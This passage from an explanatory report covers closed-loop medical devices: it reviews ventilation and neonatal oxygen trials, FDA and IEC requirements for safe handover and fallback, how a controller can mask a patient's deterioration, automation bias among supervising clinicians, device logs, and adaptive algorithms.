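Ventilation quality was better with automation (odds ratio 1.5), but the researchers had enough data to measure it in only about 13% of patients (roughly 156). In this subset, 26.9% of the automated group and 45.0% of the conventional group were in the critical zone. The detailed recordings came from centers with suitable equipment, so these patients may not represent the rest.

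Hamilton Medical started its own trial, which was to enroll 288 to 576 patients in the United States, Switzerland and France. The registry entry for the *EASiVENT Study Comparing INTELLiVENT-ASV vs Non Automated Ventilation in Adult ICU Patients* lists the trial as terminated.

### Why better settings did not free patients sooner

The conventional group got very good care, which left little for automation to correct. The group's staff had to keep breaths between 6 and 8 mL per kilogram, limit the pressure in the lungs, and check at least three times a day whether each patient could do more of the breathing. When patients entered the trial, their breaths already averaged about 6.5 mL per kilogram.

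NEJM Clinician notes that an earlier meta-analysis did find shorter ventilation with closed-loop systems during weaning, but most of its studies were small or took place in units with variable practices. That finding and ACTiVE's could both be right, because a machine that constantly checks whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator will save more time where staff check irregularly than where they follow a strict schedule. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might help more in hospitals with fewer or less experienced staff, but ACTiVE included no such hospitals.

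Many of the patients also needed a ventilator for reasons that had little to do with their lungs. Only about a third were intubated for respiratory failure. About a quarter had had a cardiac arrest, and another quarter had a neurological problem. A patient who is unconscious after a cardiac arrest may still need the breathing tube on day six, even if their lungs work well by day two, because they can't protect their airway and adjusting oxygen or pressure won't wake them.

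In both groups, staff decided when to remove the breathing tube. Under the protocol that Botta and colleagues describe, patients first had to be awake and have a good cough, a nearly normal temperature, stable blood pressure and little or no need for drugs to support it. The ventilator measures none of these. If an automated breathing trial succeeds at 10 p.m. but the team doesn't consider extubation until 8 a.m., the patient spends ten more hours on the ventilator and any time the algorithm saved is lost. ACTiVE didn't report how closely staff followed the extubation criteria, so it is unknown how often this happened.

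There is also a statistical reason to expect a disappointing result. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 1.5 ventilator-free days, assuming an average of about 20. But 36.5% of the conventional group died and counted as zero. Even if every survivor had come off the ventilator at once, the average could not have exceeded

0.635 × 28 = 17.8 days

If automation didn't prevent deaths, survivors would have had to come off the ventilator 1.5 / 0.635 = 2.4 days earlier on average to produce the whole gain. Survivors in the conventional group spent only 2.6 days on the ventilator. That figure is probably a median, and the average would be higher because a few people stay on for weeks, but most patients had little room to come off 2.4 days earlier. ACTiVE is good evidence against a large benefit in a mixed group of patients, but weaker evidence about people with badly injured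 lungs who need long ventilation, although the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on how ill patients were.

### Less work for the staff

The clearest advantage of automation is that staff adjust the ventilator less. In the ARDS study, clinicians made a median of 2 manual changes per patient over 48 hours with INTELLiVENT-ASV, compared with 17 with conventional ventilation. The total number of changes was higher with automation because the ventilator made many of its own.

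Nurses in POSITiVE changed ventilation settings by hand 0.7 times an hour with automation and 1.9 times without it. They rated the automated mode 8 out of 10 and conventional ventilation 7. Both groups had nearly six critical alarms an hour, but nurses had to do less in response to them with automation.

Fewer manual changes don't necessarily mean less work, because staff still have to watch the patient, take blood samples to check the exhaled carbon dioxide reading, and notice when the machine is compensating for a patient who is getting worse. The total time staff spend on ventilation, including checking the automation, would be a fairer measure of workload than the number of manual changes.

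*POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* describes the protocol for a follow-up trial in which workload is a main result. The trial aims to show that automation improves the quality of breathing and reduces the intensive care team's workload. For time on the ventilator, it aims to show only that automation is not worse. This is a more realistic case for the technology than the one ACTiVE tested. A hospital short of nurses could reasonably choose a ventilator that needs less attention if patients do equally well on it. The ACTiVE results support that choice but don't prove that patients do equally well, because the trial was designed to find a benefit and its results don't rule out a somewhat longer time on the ventilator.

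### Automatic oxygen for preterm infants

Extremely preterm infants need especially close control of oxygen, because too little can be fatal or cause lasting damage and too much can injure the eyes and lungs. Their saturation often drops suddenly. A nurse who turns up the oxygen during a drop has to remember to turn it down again a minute later, possibly dozens of times in a shift.

Some infant ventilators can adjust the oxygen percentage automatically, which increases the time that infants spend in the chosen saturation range. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, tested whether automatic control also prevents death and disease. They randomly assigned 1,082 infants, born between 23 and 28 weeks of pregnancy, to two groups at 32 neonatal units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Staff adjusted the oxygen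 as usual in both groups, and one group also had automatic control.

The main outcome was death or any of three serious complications: necrotizing enterocolitis (which destroys bowel tissue), bronchopulmonary dysplasia (a chronic lung disease), and severe damage to the retina. It occurred in 39% of infants with automatic control and 41% with manual control. The death rate was 9% in both groups, and the rate of each complication was similar between them.

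The trial stopped early because it recruited too slowly, so it can't rule out a worthwhile benefit or some harm (adjusted odds ratio 0.90, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24). The advantage in oxygen control may shrink outside short experiments. In *Continuous Application of Closed-Loop FiO2-Control in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2025), a study at one hospital, continuous use had a limited overall effect, although infants spent more time in the target range during their first two weeks.

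Research on automatic oxygen control more generally shows a similar gap between readings and results. Critical Care Reviews cites a 2024 review of 21 studies with 1,577 participants, in which closed-loop control increased the time within the saturation target by about 25 percentage points, equivalent to about six hours a day. The evidence that it reduced low oxygen or staff workload was less certain.

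Franz and colleagues conclude that hospitals might consider long-term use a safe way to reduce caregivers' workload. But they recorded four serious incidents involving the software, apparently without harm to any infant, and recommend testing each algorithm before routine use.

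## What must a device do to hand control back safely?

When a device stops adjusting treatment automatically, it should alert someone early enough for them to respond, and show them what it has been giving and why it stopped. Until they take over, it should continue treatment at a level that is safe without fresh readings. FDA recommends all of this in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices. Most of the guidance is not legally binding, however, and there is little experimental evidence on whether clinicians can take over in time.

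### Recommendations and binding rules

FDA lets companies depart from the guidance if their approach still satisfies the law. For many technical details, it refers them to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) uses "shall" for what a company must do to comply with the standard. But IEC publishes its standards as recommendations, so these requirements are legally binding only where a government makes them binding.

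US law requires every manufacturer to check that a device meets its specifications and its users' needs. It sets further requirements for insulin algorithms. According to FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), Tandem applied for a classification of Control-IQ in July 2019, and the agency created a new category for it that December. The category covers software that calculates doses and sends commands to a connected pump. The rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, puts this software in class II, the middle of three risk classes.

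Under the rule, a company must show that treatment stays safe when the software loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns. It must also show in a study that the intended users can operate the device safely, and prepare a training plan. The rule sets no fallback dose or time limit and leaves FDA to judge whether the company's solution is adequate, so Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 can respond differently to a lost sensor signal and both comply.

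FDA still uses the rule for new products. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) clears a Medtronic algorithm that acts on predicted low glucose. The algorithm has no screen, so its alerts reach the user through a pump or a phone app. A failure in either could leave the user unaware of a problem the algorithm has detected.

Europe has no equivalent rule for closed loops in general. The general safety requirements of the EU's Medical Device Regulation don't explicitly address them, according to *Closed loop systems*, an article by the consultancy Johner Institute. The regulation's classification rules do explicitly place closed-loop systems in class III, the highest-risk class. European countries have also adopted the IEC standard. In *Medical electrical equipment* (2021), CENELEC, Europe's electrical standards body, gave them until January 2022 to adopt the latest amendment and until July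 2024 to withdraw conflicting standards.

Adopting a standard doesn't make it compulsory for companies. CENELEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2008) described compliance as "one means of conformity" with the EU directive then in force, so a company could prove safety in another way.

### From starting the automation to restarting it

Suppose a controller infuses norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, into a patient in intensive care. The target for the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, is 65 mmHg. In this simplified example, every 0.01 micrograms of the drug per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min) raises the pressure by 1 mmHg.

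FDA recommends that, before automation starts, the device check whether it has enough information about the patient. At noon, this patient is already receiving 0.08 µg/kg/min. If nobody enters that dose and the controller starts from zero, the pressure will drop by 8 mmHg before the controller can correct it.

FDA also suggests limits on the dose, on how fast it can change, and on the total given over time, including any drug to which the body hasn't yet responded. If the designers of this controller set a maximum dose of 0.30, the device should warn staff as the dose approaches that limit, and again if it stays there longer than expected without bringing the pressure to target. Without the first warning, staff would have much less time to find the cause.

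A loose cable is an easy fault to detect, but a sensor can also drift slowly away from the true value. If the pressure sensor drifts until it reads 10 mmHg too high, the controller will keep the true pressure at 55 mmHg while the screen shows 65. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that FDA added drift to its list of sensor risks after a request from GE, and sensor failure after a request from Medtronic's respiratory business.

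Suppose the pressure signal fails at 2 p.m., after the controller has raised the dose to 0.21. If the fallback mode returns to the dose from noon, the pressure will fall to 52, and no reading will show it. Continuing at 0.21 will hold the pressure at 65 only if the patient's condition stays the same. A fallback dose that is safe for a few minutes can therefore be dangerous after an hour. FDA asks designers to consider how long users need to respond, whether they can reach the controls, and what training they need. The fallback mode should also not interfere with a person taking over.

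The person taking over needs to know more than that the signal has failed. IEC requires the device to display the current target, reading and dose, along with any other patient measurement the controller uses. FDA recommends adding the reason for the change of mode, how to fix the problem, the patient's recent vital signs and the amount of drug given during automation. The history may matter most to a nurse who arrives at 2:01, because a rise in dose from 0.08 to 0.21 in two hours is alarming even though 0.21 alone is not.

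FDA recommends that, before resuming automation, the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave by hand. If a nurse has raised the dose and given a liter of fluid, a controller that resumes at its own last dose will start at the wrong one. Some insulin pumps resume without this prompt, which suits a sleeping user but omits the check. By contrast, the Sedasys sedation system left the drug off after a red alarm until a clinician restarted it.

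Planned handovers have received less attention than faults. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* (2025) notes that research on closed-loop anesthesia has focused on control during the operation. Anesthesiologists must still switch modes by hand as the patient goes to sleep and wakes up, often while doing several other things. In Japan, where companies began promoting automated anesthesia in 2023, the anesthesiologists' society has issued standards for the hospitals and physicians that use it.

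### A steady reading can hide a patient who is getting worse

The patient in the example needed more norepinephrine because of internal bleeding. The table shows what happens if the sensor doesn't fail and nobody intervenes. The monitor sounds an alarm when the pressure falls below 60.

| Time | Pressure without the drug | Controller's dose, µg/kg/min | Pressure with the controller | Pressure at a constant dose of 0.08 |
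|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 57 | 0.08 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 p.m. | 51 | 0.14 | 65 | 59 |
| 2 p.m. | 44 | 0.21 | 65 | 52 |
| 3 p.m. | 36 | 0.29 | 65 | 44 |
| 4 p.m. | 27 | 0.30 (limit) | 57 | 35 |

At a constant dose, the alarm sounds at about 12:50. A nurse raises the dose by hand and, if the pressure keeps falling, calls a doctor to find out why. With the controller, the pressure stays at 65 until shortly after 3 p.m. and the alarm sounds at about 3:40, nearly three hours later. By then the patient has lost much more blood, and the controller can't raise the dose any further.

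FDA guidance warns of this hazard. A controller can keep a reading normal by changing the treatment, so staff lose two possible warnings, the alarm and the need to adjust the dose. The controller worked as designed, and for the first hour or two the patient was better off with a normal pressure than a low one. The danger is that norepinephrine treats the low pressure without stopping the bleeding.

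One remedy is to monitor the dose like a vital sign. FDA recommends showing both current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. In the example, an alert for a doubling of the dose would sound at about 1:15, and a warning at 80% of the limit at about 2:20. Either would give staff much more time than the pressure alarm. These alerts would also cause more false alarms, since a patient may need more norepinephrine for a less worrying reason, such as a higher dose of a sedative that lowers blood pressure.

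The same thing can happen with a ventilator. If it raises the oxygen from 40% to 80% to keep saturation at 94%, the saturation reading stays the same even though the lungs are getting much worse.

The faster a controller compensates for a problem, the longer staff may take to notice it. *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system* compared a fluid controller with medical practitioners during a simulated hemorrhage. The controller intervened significantly earlier and gave more fluid, and the heart's output stayed higher. That would help a real patient in the short term, but it could delay the signs that lead staff to look for bleeding. The comparison may favor the controller, because its designers used the same patient database to build both the algorithm and part of the simulator.

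FDA asks companies to identify where their device departs from accepted care, for example by relying on one measurement when clinicians would assess the whole patient. A nurse adjusting norepinephrine by hand might notice cold skin or a swollen abdomen, which this controller doesn't measure. The ASA suggested that FDA also classify devices by their "observability", in addition to the robustness of their sensors.

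### What automation does to the people supervising it

Researchers at the University of York say automation changes what people do, and they call the idea that it simply replaces people a fundamental fallacy. A nurse who once adjusted a drug now watches a machine adjust it, and the FDA lists several ways this can go wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to believe automated information without checking it. In the drifting-sensor example, a nurse shows this bias by accepting the reading of 65 without checking it with an arm cuff. Complacency means watching a device less often or less carefully because it seems unlikely to be wrong. It may lead the same nurse to look at the screen once an hour instead of every ten minutes.

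Staff can also lose awareness of the patient's condition. A doctor who has been supervising a controller may not know that the patient has needed more and more norepinephrine since noon, which a doctor making each dose change would know. Staff may also be wrong about what the device is doing, which is called mode confusion. For example, they may think it is still adjusting the dose when it has fallen back to a constant rate. Over months or years, clinicians who rarely set doses themselves may lose skill at doing so. They would then have to take over in the cases that the automation handles worst, with less practice than their predecessors had.

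Better automation doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which describes a scale for measuring people's tendency toward complacency, reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment it cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

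Suppose a controller fails 20 times a year in one hospital and staff catch 18 of the failures. A better controller fails only 4 times a year, but staff have stopped expecting failures and catch 3. The hospital is safer overall, because undetected failures fall from two a year to one. But the share of failures that staff miss rises from 10% to 25%, and a company that counts on staff to catch failures should account for that increase.

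FDA recommends training in which users experience automation failures and their own complacency. This is sensible, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that attempts to reduce automation bias have had little success, including exposing people to failures, teaching them about the bias and prompting them to check. Some people looked at information that showed the automation was wrong and still made the error. A design that needs less vigilance, such as an alert for a rising dose, may therefore help more than additional training.

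### Experiments with clinicians

The most direct experiment would make a dosing controller fail without warning while clinicians supervised it, and time how long they took to notice and regain control. The available medical studies mostly test something easier, such as whether clinicians accept bad advice.

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in 10%. The paper also cites a study of electronic prescribing in which incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

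Doctors did better in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time, so giving physicians more room to reason for themselves did not automatically help.

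This is good evidence that physicians can correct a poor recommendation when they have to make the decision themselves, but weaker evidence about closed loops, where the dose changes even when no one is paying attention and a supervisor must first notice that a decision is needed.

Simulated wards let researchers study physicians in more realistic conditions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined six simulated sepsis patients, with an experimenter playing the nurse, and prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for the next hour. Researchers used eye tracking to examine how the physicians responded to safe and unsafe AI recommendations. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the researchers' safety ratings 93% of the time, so a doctor looking for unsafe advice could usually recognize it. Researchers could adapt this setup to test a controller that goes wrong after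 two hours of dosing.

Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 anesthetists in Hong Kong to automated or manual record keeping in a realistic simulation and studied how well they monitored the patient (*Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*). A study of that size can reliably detect only a large difference, and automating records is very different from automating drug delivery.

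None of these studies measures how quickly clinicians take over from a failed dosing controller, or how much skill they lose after months of using one. FDA raises both concerns in its guidance but gives no figures for either. It also warns that simulations may miss errors that appear only in real use, and recommends recording during clinical trials how users respond when a device enters fallback mode. The anesthesia and ventilation trials could have provided much of the missing evidence if they had reported every takeover, its cause and how long it took.

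### What the log can prove

After an incident, investigators need to know what the device measured, what it delivered and what people did. The table compares what a log must contain under the IEC standard and the binding US rule for insulin algorithms with the items FDA's guidance recommends.

| Item | IEC standard | FDA guidance | US insulin algorithm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and sensor readings | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
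| Doses ordered by the controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, with confirmations from the pump |
| Changes of mode | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Settings and commands entered by people | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Alarms | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, with acknowledgements |
| Faults and lost connections | Not listed | Entry into fallback mode | Yes |

A log that recorded only the IEC minimum could show that norepinephrine rose from 0.08 to 0.30, but not whether anyone saw a warning. The insulin rule's minimum would include the warning and its acknowledgement, but not necessarily the readings that triggered it. Many devices record more than they have to, but the 670G's data still left some exits from automated mode unexplained.

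It is also unclear how long a device must keep its log. IEC recommends "a reasonable period of time", and the US rule requires an "adequate" period. FDA recommends that the device's instructions state who has access to the log. Access matters to a patient or nurse who disputes the company's account of an incident.

Suppose the log in the bleeding example shows a warning at 2:20, an acknowledgement at 2:21 and no further action until 3:40. The acknowledgement doesn't prove that the nurse understood the warning or could have left another patient to deal with it, even though the delay looks bad for the nurse. If the device had already given ten false warnings that day, the log should show those too, because they would help explain the nurse's response.

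A log is also incomplete evidence against someone who did override. If a doctor raises the limit at 3:10 and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm, the log records the higher dose and what followed. It can't show what would have happened if the doctor had kept the old limit when the pressure was about to fall. The fairest test is whether the decision was reasonable given what the doctor could see at 3:10.

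Neither the US rule nor the IEC standard determines who is legally to blame for an injury. But if a device's instructions tell users to recognize a danger and step in, FDA recommends that the company provide test results showing that relying on users is an adequate safeguard. If those tests showed that half of nurses missed a warning, the company would have a weak case for blaming a nurse who missed it in practice.

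Responsibility is harder to assign when the sensor, algorithm and pump come from different companies. The FDA rule therefore requires the maker of an insulin algorithm to have a plan with the other manufacturers for reporting injuries and for handling and investigating complaints. Without a plan, each company could blame another's device for a failure, and they might all fail to examine the connection between the devices.

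### Controllers that learn or change after approval

The IEC standard covers adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simple formulas. FDA's guidance covers them too, but it doesn't aim to give specific advice on machine learning. FDA asks companies to discuss the design and test plan with the agency in advance. Their application should describe the model, how they trained it, and how the people in the training and test data represent the intended patients.

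Engineers can work out from a PID formula how the dose will respond to a given reading. With a neural network, they may have to rely much more on testing its outputs, and a good average can hide poor results in difficult cases. Sivaraman and colleagues compared their AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 sepsis patients had received, and found the recommendations better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. A controller with the same weakness would perform well in most tests, but a human would most need to take over in the cases where doing so is hardest.

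Another approach is to define the hazards first and then test for them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards to assess the safety of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning program that recommends sepsis treatment. Testers can check for a hazard, such as a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug, without understanding every calculation inside the program. But these checks protect patients only from hazards that someone has already identified.

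A device can also keep learning after it goes on sale. The iLet, for example, changes its doses as it collects data, but its learning rules stay the same, so regulators can test those rules and their limits before approval.

When a company changes the algorithm itself, FDA may need to review the new version. FDA (2025) cleared the updated Omnipod 5 algorithm on December 3, almost six months after receiving the application. Since 2022, US law has let the agency approve a plan for specific future changes, which the company can then make without a new application each time.

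A software update meant to improve dosing can also affect the handover. If the new version waits longer before sounding an alarm, an experienced user may take the silence to mean that all is well. The FDA recommends that the instructions explain how to check every mode and safety feature after a software update. Companies should also watch for changes to parts made by others, since a new sensor version could alter the readings the controller depends on.
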